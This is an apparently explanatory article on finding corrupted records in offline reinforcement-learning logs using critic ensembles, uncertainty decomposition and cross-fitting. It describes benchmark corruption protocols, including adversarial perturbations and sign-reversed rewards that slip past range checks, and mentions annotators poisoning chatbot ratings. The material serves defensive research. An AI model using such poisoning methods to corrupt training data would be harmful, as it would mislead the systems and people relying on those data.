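# Using ensemble disagreement and entropy to find corrupted training data in learned value functions

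## Value functions, their training data and two kinds of uncertainty

A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from an action. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, the system uses these estimates to choose between actions. Engineers often fit value functions to a fixed log of past experience, such as a hospital's treatment records, a robot's sensor readings, or people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Some records may be wrong because a sensor failed, a clerk typed the wrong dose, or an annotator deliberately gave high marks to harmful answers. The wrong records aren't labeled, and a log of a million records is too long to check by hand.

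One proposed remedy is to train the value function so that it also yields a measure of uncertainty, compute that measure for every record, and treat the records with the highest uncertainty as possibly corrupted. Whether this works depends on an empirical claim about corrupted data, and stating that claim requires some terminology.

### Transitions, targets and updates

The log consists of transitions. Each transition records the state (a description of the situation at one moment), the action, the numerical reward that followed, and the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35.

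A Q-function, or critic, is a value function that takes a state and an action and returns the estimated sum of discounted future rewards. A log of single steps does not contain that sum, so training has to build a substitute for it from each transition. The substitute is the target. In Q-learning, the standard method that Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sets out, it is the recorded reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

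target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. (Other methods use the action that the current policy would choose.) The difference between the target and the current prediction is the residual, and each update moves the prediction a fraction η of the way towards the target:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η · (target − Q(s, a))

Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The target is 1 + 9 = 10, the residual is 5, and the estimate rises to 5.5. If a fault changes the reward from 1 to 11, the target becomes 20, the residual becomes 15, and the estimate rises to 6.5. A wrong next state changes the discounted value term instead. With the correct reward but a recorded next state whose best action is worth 0, the target drops to 1 and the estimate falls to 4.6.

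The error then travels. Because each target contains an estimate of the next state's value, a mistake in that estimate enters the targets of the states that lead to it. Murphy gives an example with three states in a row and a reward of 1 for the last step. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the last step acquires the value 1 in the first episode, the step before it acquires 0.9 in the second, and the first step acquires 0.81 in the third. Take a fixed log with one record of each step, and let the final reward read 10 by mistake:

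| Step | Its own record | Value from the correct log | Value from the faulty log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | wrong | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | correct | 0.9 | 9 |
| First | correct | 0.81 | 8.1 |

Two correct records now have badly wrong values. After training has settled, each value matches its target exactly, so all three residuals are zero and a search of this log for large residuals would find nothing.

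More correct data reduces the error. If the data also held nine correct records of the last step, a least-squares fit would average the ten rewards to 1.9, and the error there would shrink from 9 to 0.9. An inflated value tends to spread to earlier steps because the target uses the maximum over actions. A deflated value can lower the target only to the value of the next-best action, but it may still make the policy avoid a good action. In most applications, a neural network represents the Q-function and all its estimates share the same weights, so an update towards a wrong target also shifts the estimates for similar states and actions.

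### Learning from a log that nobody can extend

An ordinary reinforcement learner can correct a false value by trying the action and observing what happens. Offline reinforcement learning removes this safeguard. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the best possible policy from a static set of transitions, with no further interaction with the environment. They give health care as an example of where this is useful, since a half-trained policy should not treat patients but past treatment histories already exist.

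The main difficulty is distributional shift. A policy that improves on the logged behaviour has to act differently from it, so it reaches states where the log has little data and the estimates may be badly wrong. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bound from imitation learning, where the log supplies the correct action for every state. If the learned policy errs at a rate ε on the logged states, the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as εH², compared with εH if the learner can collect correct labels for the states it visits. At ε = 0.01 and H = 20, these are 4 and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

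Designers respond by holding the policy close to the data, or by lowering the estimated value of actions that the data do not contain. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes most offline methods as a balance between improving on the logged behaviour and constraints of this kind. This approach makes sense if the log is right, but it ties the policy to any mistakes in the log. For example, a record might give a dose of 50 mg where the nurse gave 5 mg and the patient recovered. The algorithm would then treat 50 mg as an action that the data contain and that led to a good outcome.

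The amount of damage depends on the method. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, added random noise to 30 per cent of the transitions in simulated robot tasks, corrupting states, actions, rewards and next states in separate tests. Two leading methods that rely on pessimistic value estimates lost much of their performance. Behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions, lost only 0.4 per cent on average. It ignores rewards and next states, so faults in them have no effect, and random noise in the actions probably largely averages out. However, behaviour cloning does not try to improve on the logged behaviour.

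Implicit Q-learning (IQL) falls in between, and it held up well against three of the four kinds of noise in the same tests. It also copies logged actions, but it weights each one by the exponential of its advantage, the amount by which the action's estimated value exceeds that of the state. With the scaling constant at 1, an action with an advantage of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an action with an advantage of 0. So a corrupted reward that inflates an action's advantage also makes the policy copy that action more.

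### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Using uncertainty to detect corrupted data requires distinguishing between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a fair coin toss, for which even the best possible model can only give even odds, however many past tosses it has observed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more data would reduce it. In their example, someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may also give even odds, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

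Both kinds of uncertainty occur in a log of transitions. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 at random, aleatoric uncertainty about its reward remains however many times the action appears in the log. There is epistemic uncertainty about an action's average reward when the action appears only twice, even if its reward never varies.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one may add. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once a second is added, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. Corruption is somewhat similar. If a faulty sensor spoils one reading in twenty, more readings from that sensor won't reduce the scatter, but a column recording when the sensor was failing would explain most of it.

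### Ensembles and posteriors

A single Q-function returns a number without indicating how reliable it is. An ensemble provides some indication through the spread of its members' predictions, called ensemble disagreement. The members are models trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. They should make similar predictions where the training data determine the answer, but their predictions can differ where the data allow several answers.

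Bayesian statistics offers a more principled version of the same idea. A Bayesian method first weights every Q-function the network could represent by how plausible it seems before seeing the data, then adjusts the weights according to how well each function fits the log. The adjusted weights form the posterior, a distribution over Q-functions. If the posterior concentrates on functions that agree about an action's value, epistemic uncertainty about that action is low.

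Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it. They pick a simple family of distributions and adjust its settings until it is as close to the true posterior as the family allows. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), for instance, gives each weight in the network its own bell curve, with a mean and a variance to fit. An ensemble can also approximate the posterior. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) treats the ensemble's members as samples from the posterior. Five or ten members is a small sample, and members that share a design and a dataset may also make the same mistakes.

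### Splitting the variance

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, each member has to predict a spread as well as a mean. In reinforcement learning the natural choice is the return distribution, the learned distribution of total future reward after an action. Depeweg and colleagues apply the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability:

total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

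The mean of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, because it measures the average scatter that would remain if we knew which member was right. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' means, which measures how much they disagree about the expected value.

If two ensemble members predict means of 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 1. The means average 12 and each lies 2 away from that, so their variance, the epistemic part, is 4. The total variance is 5. (The variance of the means here divides by the number of members. Some software divides by one fewer, which would give 8, and the two parts would no longer add up to the total variance.) Two members that both predict a mean of 12 with variance 5 have the same total, but all of it is aleatoric. Ordinary Q-functions output only means, so an ensemble of them gives the epistemic part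 but not the aleatoric part.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked well in a small test by Depeweg and colleagues. They drew 750 points from a wavy curve whose noise varied along its length, with many points in three clusters and few between them. The fitted model's epistemic uncertainty rose where points were scarce. Its total uncertainty did not single out those regions, because the varying noise hid the effect of scarce data. This is mixed evidence for detecting corrupted data, because epistemic uncertainty identified sparse data and none of the points were corrupted.

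There are also limits to what the two numbers mean. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that models can agree on mean and variance while placing their probability in quite different places. One member might predict a return of exactly −1 or +1 with equal odds, and another a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula then reports no epistemic uncertainty at all, although the two disagree about nearly everything else. (Entropy, a different measure of spread, can register the difference.)

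*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that researchers use the two words for too many different quantities, and that the usual entropy-based formulas only estimate how much uncertainty further data would remove, sometimes very inaccurately. It also argues that a model's uncertainty describes the model's own predictions, which need not match the process that produced the data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also addresses the complaint that the distinction is overloaded. The scores can still be useful for ranking records, but a high "epistemic" score does not prove that the model lacks knowledge, let alone that a record is false.

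### The hypothesis

Uncertainty-based detection rests on the hypothesis that corrupted samples leave the model more uncertain than clean ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this hypothesis in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. They reason that every item in a transition bears on the value of the action, so a fault in any item makes that value harder to estimate, and the learned distribution of values spreads out. They write that corrupted data "often" has this effect.

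A score can help even if it misses some corrupted records, provided that corrupted records tend to rank above clean ones. But the hypothesis does not specify whether corruption should raise aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and the answer probably varies with the record. A false reward among hundreds of correct ones for the same action mostly adds scatter, which tends to raise the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Where the log has few records, a false one may instead make the ensemble members disagree, which raises epistemic uncertainty. However, a correct record there can also have a high epistemic score simply because it is rare.

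## Defining the corruption to be found

Testing that hypothesis requires first deciding what counts as corruption. Researchers need to know which records are false, so they take a clean log and corrupt it themselves. They choose which element to change (state, action, reward or next state), what share of the records to change, how much to change them, and whether to set the new values randomly or adversarially. Each choice affects how easy the corruption is to find.

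The effect of corruption on training depends on which element is false. A false reward or next state makes the target wrong, while a false state or action pairs the target with the wrong input, as with the 5 mg dose logged as 50 mg.

### The RIQL protocol

In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced a widely reused protocol for corrupting data, along with Robust IQL (RIQL), a version of IQL that limits the influence of extreme targets. They started from public logs of three simulated robots, Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, recorded while another agent was still learning to control them. The corruption rate c is the share of transitions to change, and the scale ε limits the size of each change. The main tests use c = 0.3 and ε = 1.

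To corrupt states at random, the protocol picks 30 per cent of the transitions by chance and adds noise to every dimension of the state:

corrupted reading = reading + λ · (standard deviation of that reading in the log)

Here λ is a fresh random number between −ε and ε for each dimension. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, a reading of 10 degrees can become anything from 6 to 14. Actions and next states are corrupted in the same way.

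The largest possible change is therefore one standard deviation, and most changes are smaller. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.58. A single corrupted reading will usually stay within the range the log covers, so a check for impossible values would miss most corrupted readings. However, each dimension gets its own noise, so the readings in a corrupted state may be inconsistent with each other. For example, a knee angle and a body height can each be ordinary but impossible in combination.

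The protocol also leaves a clue unrelated to uncertainty. An ordinary log records each reading twice, as the next state of one transition and as the state of the following one, but the protocol changes only one copy. If the log keeps the steps in order, comparing the copies would expose nearly every corrupted state without training any model. A real sensor fault would usually corrupt both copies, so this comparison would usually miss it. Yang and colleagues note that corrupting states and corrupting next states are equivalent for a method that learns from whole sequences, because a sequence stores each reading once.

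In the adversarial version, the attacker first trains a critic on the clean log. For each of the chosen transitions, an optimiser searches within the same bounds for the state, action or next state to which that critic gives the lowest value. Random noise raises some values and lowers others, whereas these changes are all chosen to lower them. The protocol still selects the 30 per cent of records to change at random, although a real attacker might well concentrate on a few decisions that matter most. The simulated attacker also has no detector to evade.

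Later papers use the same formulas with different numbers. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses the random and adversarial versions at 30 per cent. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the same noise to systems that learn first from a log and then from live experience, and in one setting it corrupts half of the recorded states.

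### Random and adversarial rewards

The rule of equal bounds does not apply to rewards. Random corruption replaces the recorded reward with one drawn uniformly between −30 and 30. Yang and colleagues chose this wide range because they had noticed that offline algorithms tend to tolerate small random errors in rewards. Adversarial corruption only reverses the sign, so a reward of 3 becomes −3.

Suppose that every correct record of some action has a reward of 3, and that each version corrupts 30 per cent of those records:

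| Log | Recorded rewards | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Random corruption | 3, or anything from −30 to 30 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial corruption | 3 or −3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Reversing the sign of the rewards moves the average twice as far as replacing them with random ones, with less than a third of the scatter. A score that measures spread would therefore probably respond more strongly to the random rewards, even though the reversed ones bias the value more. If correct rewards elsewhere in the log run from −3 to 3, a simple range check would catch nine in ten of the random rewards and none of the reversed ones. The reversed, or adversarial, rewards can thus be harder to notice, but they still do harm. Ordinary IQL averaged about 59 points over the three robots with random rewards and 58 with reversed ones, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

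The protocol also produces corrupted records that hardly differ from clean ones. For example, a reward of 0.01 becomes −0.01, and the noise added to a state can be close to zero. A detector that misses such a record is penalized even though the mistake has almost no consequences.

### Several faults at once

The mixed version of the protocol corrupts all four elements in four separate passes. Each pass picks its own random share of the transitions, so the passes overlap only by chance. A record escapes one pass at 30 per cent with probability 0.7 and escapes all four with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The share of records with at least one false element is therefore

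1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

In their own mixed tests, Yang and colleagues used rates of 10 and 20 per cent, which corrupt 34 and 59 per cent of the records. A separate group, also Yang and colleagues, published the entropy-based method TRACER in 2024 and tested it with all four kinds of corruption at 30 per cent each. If the corruption passes were independent, as in the RIQL protocol, about three quarters of the records in that test were corrupted.

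Mixed tests labelled "30 per cent" can differ. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* mixes corruption of states, actions and rewards but leaves out next states. At 30 per cent for each, this mixture would corrupt about 66 per cent of the records.

When 76 per cent of records are corrupted, flagging records at random is right 76 per cent of the time, so a detector with that precision is no better than chance. Removing every corrupted record would leave the learner with less than a quarter of the log. Many of the removed records would still be partly useful, since about 41 per cent of all records have exactly one false element and three correct ones. A single score per record cannot show which element is false.

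Corruption affects the value estimates more widely. The target depends on the reward and the next state, and both are correct in only 49 per cent of the records. Even in those records, the estimated value of the next state comes from a model that was also trained on the other 51 per cent.

### Heavy-tailed targets

Corrupted next states and corrupted rewards both enter the target but affect it very differently. Yang and colleagues trained IQL for three million steps on logs of the Hopper and Walker2d robots, then examined the distribution of targets across 2,048 samples. Corrupted next states gave the distribution heavy tails, meaning that extreme targets were much more common than in a bell curve, while corrupted rewards hardly changed it.

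They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Fourth powers give extreme values great weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A hundred targets split evenly between −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, but moving one target at each end out to −10 and 10 raises it to about 23.

Rewards as large as 30 probably leave so little trace because the targets are much larger. The discount factor in these tests is 0.99, so a steady reward of 3 per step adds up to a value of 300. If the targets in a clean log have a standard deviation of 100, the random rewards in the table above raise it only to about 100.5. A corrupted next state, by contrast, makes the network estimate the value of a combination of readings that the robot may never have produced, and that estimate can be wrong by any amount.

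Detecting a fault therefore depends as much on which quantity is examined as on the size of the fault. A reward of 30 stands out among rewards between −3 and 3, but is hard to notice among targets in the hundreds. Corrupted next states push some targets far from the rest, so a search for extreme targets might find the worst of them, but it would miss any corrupted next state whose estimated value is ordinary. It could also flag correct records, because the kurtosis describes the targets as a whole and does not show that the extreme ones come from corrupted records.

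### A corrupted share or a corruption budget

The benchmarks describe corruption by the share of records that are false. Theoretical work often uses a cumulative budget instead. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure how far the corruption shifts the expected target of each record, and add up the absolute shifts over n episodes of H steps:

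ζ = sum over all records of |correct expected target − corrupted expected target|

Rewards are scaled so that an episode's total never exceeds 1, so one record can use up at most 1 unit of the corruption budget. A log of 1,000 episodes with 10 steps each has 10,000 records. With a budget of 100, an adversary could make 100 records (1 per cent) wrong by the maximum amount, or make all 10,000 wrong by 0.01 each.

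Ye and colleagues treat the fixed share as a special case of the budget, with the share equal to ζ/(nH). For learning a good policy, the total may be all that matters: their guarantee limits the extra loss from corruption to an amount proportional to ζ/n, however the adversary spreads it. For detection the two cases have little in common. The first contains 100 records to find. In the second there are no clean records to compare with, so ranking corrupted records above clean ones has no meaning. Their learner does not try to identify the false records, and the theory assumes only that it knows the total. (Nobody would know that total in practice, and in their experiments they tuned the setting that depends on it.)

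This form of the budget covers rewards and next states. Yang and colleagues add a term for states and actions, based on how far the corruption changes the frequency of each action in a state. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, the error that corruption causes in IQL shrinks towards zero as the log grows, provided the budget grows more slowly than the log. Their benchmark does not meet this condition, because its corruption rate is fixed at 30 per cent and a log ten times as long therefore contains about ten times as much corruption. The theorem does not imply that more data of the same quality would solve the problem.

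The two approaches can also differ in when the corruption happens. The RIQL protocol corrupts a finished log, so a false record leaves later ones intact. In the theory of Ye and colleagues, the adversary interferes during data collection, and a change at one step alters everything that follows. Suppose a monitor shows a false blood pressure and a nurse adjusts the dose to match. The log then correctly records an unsuitable dose and the patient's reaction to it. It isn't obvious whether a detector should flag these later records, which are accurate but result from an error. Ye and colleagues call it hard and unnecessary to describe the change to each record separately, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves a detector with no labels to predict.

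### Random actions

In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) use "corruption" to mean random actions introduced while the data are being collected. They modified the collection rule so that 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the actions were uniformly random in two simulated tasks, one in which a robot arm moves a cube and one in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze.

This differs from the random action noise in the RIQL protocol, where the log contains an action the robot did not take. If the robot carries out the random actions, as a change to the collection rule suggests, then each record is a correct account of what the robot did and what followed. The data are worse for imitation, but a value function can learn well from them and may even benefit from the more varied actions. An uncertainty score could still rank these records high because such actions are rare,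 and a filter would then discard correct information about what happens after a poor action. Good performance under this kind of corruption therefore shows that a method tolerates poor actions, but not that it can find false records.

### Faults that the protocols leave out

Both Yang groups cite failing sensors and malicious interference as reasons for their work, but the benchmark faults are simpler than most real ones. The RIQL protocol picks records independently, so a corrupted record usually has correct neighbours that contradict it. If 30 per cent of records are corrupted, the probability that ten similar records are all corrupted is about six in a million.

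A drifting sensor's error, by contrast, grows gradually. At 0.001 standard deviations per step, it reaches one standard deviation, the largest error the main tests allow, after 1,000 steps. But each reading differs from the one before by almost the correct amount, and both copies of each reading agree. There is also no natural point at which the records become corrupted, so a tester would have to pick a threshold, and the detector's measured accuracy would depend on it.

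A consistently biased source is probably harder still. If one hospital ward enters every dose in the wrong unit, or one annotator rates every answer on a certain topic and always gives harmful ones high marks, all the records about those cases are wrong in the same way. The scatter is low, more data from the same source would only reinforce the mistake, and no correct record nearby contradicts it. A sign reversal in the RIQL protocol is also consistent, but it affects only 30 per cent of the records, which leaves a correct majority to compare with. To imitate a biased source, a benchmark would have to corrupt whole groups of related records, such as all those from one ward or annotator.

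## Scoring samples by ensemble disagreement

The simplest detector uses only an ensemble of ordinary critics. It gives a transition a high score when the critics' estimates of its value differ widely.

### The procedure

1. Train K critics on the log, each from different random starting weights.
2. Evaluate every critic on the state and action of every transition.
3. Take the standard deviation of the K estimates for each transition.
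4. Adjust for the scale of the values, if they vary widely across the log.
5. Rank the transitions from the highest score to the lowest.

Suppose five critics estimate the value of a transition at 98, 101, 99, 102 and 100. The mean is 100, the squared deviations add up to 10, and the standard deviation is √(10/5), or 1.4. For another transition, their estimates are 60, 95, 120, 80 and 105, with a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 20.6, so it ranks as far more suspicious.

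The fourth step matters because a spread of 20 is a stronger sign of disagreement among values near 20 than among values near 2,000. The adjustment has to differ between records, since dividing every score by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged. Dividing by the mean estimate gives 0.014 and 0.22 for the two transitions above, but it inflates scores when the mean is near zero. For example, a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 5. It's safer to group records with similar mean values and rank them within each group.

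Ye and colleagues skip this step. They use the raw standard deviation across ten critics to limit the influence of uncertain records, and they treat any value below 1 as 1. The result therefore depends on the units of the reward. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would reduce the two standard deviations above to 0.014 and 0.206, and both would count as 1.

There is some direct evidence that the score responds to corruption. RIQL trains three or five critics, and Yang and colleagues measured how far a low quantile of their estimates falls below the mean. With five critics, the 25th percentile is the second-lowest estimate, so the gap is 1 for the first transition above and 12 for the second. For several ensemble sizes and quantiles, the gap was larger on the corrupted part of the log than on the clean part. However, many individual clean and corrupted transitions could still have similar gaps.

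Yang and colleagues also point out that offline methods normally use ensembles to penalize actions outside the log, whereas a detector has to score records inside it. Most evidence on how to build a good Q-ensemble comes from work on penalizing actions, and some of it does not apply to scoring logged records.

### The number of critics

A standard deviation computed from a few estimates is imprecise. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the typical relative error of their standard deviation is about 1/√(2(K − 1)) for K critics, which is 35 per cent for five critics, 24 per cent for ten and 9 per cent for 64. Five critics are therefore enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 1.4 from one of 20.6, but not from one of 1.8.

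Some published ensembles are much larger. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports that its basic method, SAC-N, needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper tasks. SAC-N uses the lowest of the N critics' estimates, which tends to fall as N grows. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 critics and about 3 with 500. A large ensemble therefore partly serves to make SAC-N more pessimistic, which is unnecessary when scoring samples by the standard deviation.

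The MSG method gives a better comparison because it uses the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) reports no noticeable difference between 4 and 64 critics on Hopper and similar robots. In a harder task, in which a simulated ant crosses a large maze, 64 critics raised the score from 47 to 73 in one version and from 58 to 71 in another. These scores measure the learned policy and are not direct evidence of how well the ensemble ranks records. Ten critics are probably a sensible start, and training a second set of ten would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

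The time and memory needed to train an ensemble depend on the hardware and the code. An and colleagues found that 500 critics took only about twice as long per round of training as the usual two, because the graphics processor runs them in parallel, though they used four times the memory. In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, 64 separate networks trained at about a sixth of the speed of four. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists heavy computation as a drawback of plain ensembles.

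Critics can share most of their layers to save time, but Ghasemipour and colleagues found three efficient designs very unreliable in the mazes.

### Sources of diversity

Critics with the same starting weights, trained on the same data in the same order, would never disagree. Ensembles usually get their diversity from random starting weights, and *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) describes such ensembles as a dominant tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty. The main advantage of random starting weights is that every critic can be trained on the whole log. But the resulting spread measures how much the estimates depend on those weights, not how much they might change with another sample of data.

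Resampling captures that second source. Each critic gets its own log of the original size, drawn from the original with replacement, so some records appear several times and about 37 per cent never appear. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) measures the two sources separately in classification. It trains B models on the full dataset, then draws B resampled datasets and trains B models on each. Differences between models that share a dataset come from the training procedure, and differences between datasets come from the sampling. With B = 5 this takes 30 networks, which is practical for small critics.

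A third option is to add a loss term that rewards diversity. An and colleagues do this in EDAC, which needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks. They noticed that critics often have similar slopes, meaning that a small change in the action moves all the estimates in the same direction by similar amounts. EDAC penalizes this similarity. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the diversity term as improving uncertainty estimates.

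The term may do little to detect corrupted records, though. Its derivation assumes that all critics agree on the value of each logged action, and the term spreads their estimates only for nearby actions. Suppose two critics give a logged action the value 100. If both have a slope of 2, both estimate 101 for an action half a unit away. If their slopes are 2 and −2, they estimate 101 and 99 for that nearby action, which reveals some uncertainty. The record's score is zero in both cases because the critics still agree on the logged action.

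Another technique adds a fixed random function, called a prior, to each critic. The trainable part learns to cancel the prior where there are data, and elsewhere the priors keep the critics' predictions different. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* on a synthetic curve with clusters of data. Between the clusters, the spread of predictions collapsed both in a plain ensemble of ten and with the usual priors, which are random neural networks. With priors built from random waves of a chosen length, the spread grew with distance from the data.

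In a value function, however, the prior also enters the target. Training the critic then amounts to fitting its trainable part to an altered reward:

altered reward = r + γ · prior(s′, a′) − prior(s, a)

With γ = 0.99 and priors of 3 in the next state and −2 in the current one, this adds 4.97 to the reward. Each critic in effect learns from its own set of corrupted rewards, which is a drawback when the critics are used to detect corrupted rewards. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid the problem by training separate networks for the value and for the effect of the prior. On a simulated pole-balancing task, this made the uncertainty better at identifying unfamiliar states and more closely related to the error in the value. The test did not include corrupted records.

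### Shared and independent targets

Each critic needs a target, and the targets can be independent or shared. With independent targets, critic i learns from its own estimate of the next state:

targetᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

When critics share targets, they all learn from the same number for each sample. For example, the target can be the recorded reward plus the discounted minimum of the critics' estimates, or the same sum with the minimum replaced by the estimates' mean minus their standard deviation.

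Suppose two critics value the next state at 80 and 120, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If each critic computes its target from its own value, the targets are 73 and 109, with a standard deviation of 18. If both critics instead use the mean of the two values minus their standard deviation, 100 − 20 = 80, both targets are 73 and no longer reflect the disagreement about the next state.

For learning a policy, Ghasemipour and colleagues make a strong case for independent targets. They analysed critics that are extremely wide networks, for which the mathematics is tractable. With independent targets, each critic's deviations accumulate over the steps, and the method takes the standard deviation at the end. If the critics share targets, the method instead takes a standard deviation at each step and then accumulates those. Some of the weights in that sum can be negative, because raising the estimate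 for one action can lower it for another, and negative weights can turn a penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

They checked this with small random datasets and linear critics. In 1,000 runs, after they excluded those in which training could diverge, 221 had a bonus somewhere instead of a penalty. In the ant mazes, shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics, while MSG did well. The code for the two methods differs by only two lines.

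The choice is less clear for ranking records. Independent targets can help when a record's next state is false, because the critics may disagree about that unfamiliar state, and their disagreement propagates back to the record. But disagreement also propagates to correct records. With γ = 0.99, a standard deviation of 20 at one step can add about 12 to the standard deviation of a record fifty steps earlier, so a stretch of correct data may rank high because it leads to one poorly known state.

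Shared targets keep the score more local but hide this evidence of a false next state. RIQL's critics share a target, and their estimates still spread more on corrupted data, so some signal appears even without independent targets. A direct test would be to train one ensemble with shared targets and one with independent targets on the same corrupted log, then compare their rankings.

### Memorised records

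The training loss is a more serious problem. It penalizes every gap between a critic's estimate and its target, so it pulls the critics' estimates together on each logged record. An and colleagues give this as the reason their critics disagreed less about logged actions than about random ones.

Training pulls the critics towards a wrong target just as strongly as towards a correct one. Suppose similar records support a value of about 100, but a false reward gives one record a target of 130. A flexible network can fit 100 on the other records and 130 on the false one. After long training, five critics might estimate 129.8, 130.1, 130.0, 129.9 and 130.2 for the false record. The standard deviation of these estimates is only 0.14, so scoring by disagreement ranks the record among the least suspicious in the log.

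Memorisation is more likely when the network is larger or the log is smaller. RIQL's networks have two hidden layers of 256 units each, or about 70,000 weights for the Hopper robot, and most logs in the same benchmark hold a million transitions. A network this small cannot memorise them all, which may be why the RIQL critics still disagreed more on corrupted records.

Scoring earlier in training would avoid some of it. At the very start, the disagreement reflects only the random weights. But networks tend to fit patterns that many records share before they fit exceptions, so there is probably a period in which the critics agree on ordinary records and not yet on the exceptions. The log does not show when that period ends. Value functions also need many updates to carry a reward back to earlier steps, so early estimates may be poor even for correct records. Averaging the score over several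 points in training would at least avoid depending on a single one.

### Cross-fitting

A more dependable remedy is cross-fitting, which scores each record only with critics that did not train on it. For example, one could divide the log into five parts, train five critics on four of the parts, use them to score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This takes 25 training runs instead of 5, each on 80 per cent of the data.

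The split between training and held-out data should keep each episode whole. Neighbouring transitions share readings, so if the split separates them, a reading from a held-out transition can also appear in the training data.

Resampling requires less computation, since each critic's training sample already omits about 37 per cent of the records. With ten critics, a record is omitted from 3.7 samples on average. About 7 per cent of records are omitted from fewer than two, which is too few to compute a spread. One can also compare the critics trained on a record with those trained without it. Suppose three critics trained on the false record above estimate 129, 130 and 131, and two trained without it estimate 100 and 101. The standard deviation of all five estimates is 14.5, so the record stands out again, although a correct record of a rare event could produce the same pattern.

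Full cross-fitting also limits what the standard deviation can detect. The held-out critics were not trained on the record, so their estimates for its state and action are the same whether its reward and next state are right or wrong. The standard deviation can therefore flag only an unusual state or action. Under some conditions, this limit applies even to critics trained on the record, as a later section explains. To find a false reward, the detector has to compare the estimates with the record's target.

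### Agreement against the record

This comparison gives a different signal, and people often confuse it with disagreement between the critics. The table applies both to the estimates from the first example, now assumed to come from held-out critics:

| Estimates | Target | Standard deviation | Distance from mean to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 101, 99, 102, 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 98, 101, 99, 102, 100 | 130 | 1.4 | 30 |
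| 60, 95, 120, 80, 105 | 92 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 60, 95, 120, 80, 105 | 130 | 20.6 | 38 |

The record in the second row is the most suspicious, because the five critics' predictions are close together and the target lies 21 standard deviations from their mean. A ranking by disagreement would place it below the records in the last two rows. The target in the last row is farther from the mean in absolute terms, but that distance is only 1.8 standard deviations, so the predictions vary too much to show that the record is wrong.

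Dividing the distance by the standard deviation combines the two signals, but it doesn't account for ordinary randomness in the outcomes. If correct targets for this action vary with a standard deviation of 10, the total variance is 2 + 100 = 102, and the distance in the second row falls from 21 standard deviations to 3.

Critics that predict return distributions can estimate that randomness. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) averages the critics' distributions and takes the variance of the result. This estimate is probably too large for this purpose, because it includes random events at later steps, which a target replaces with an estimated average.

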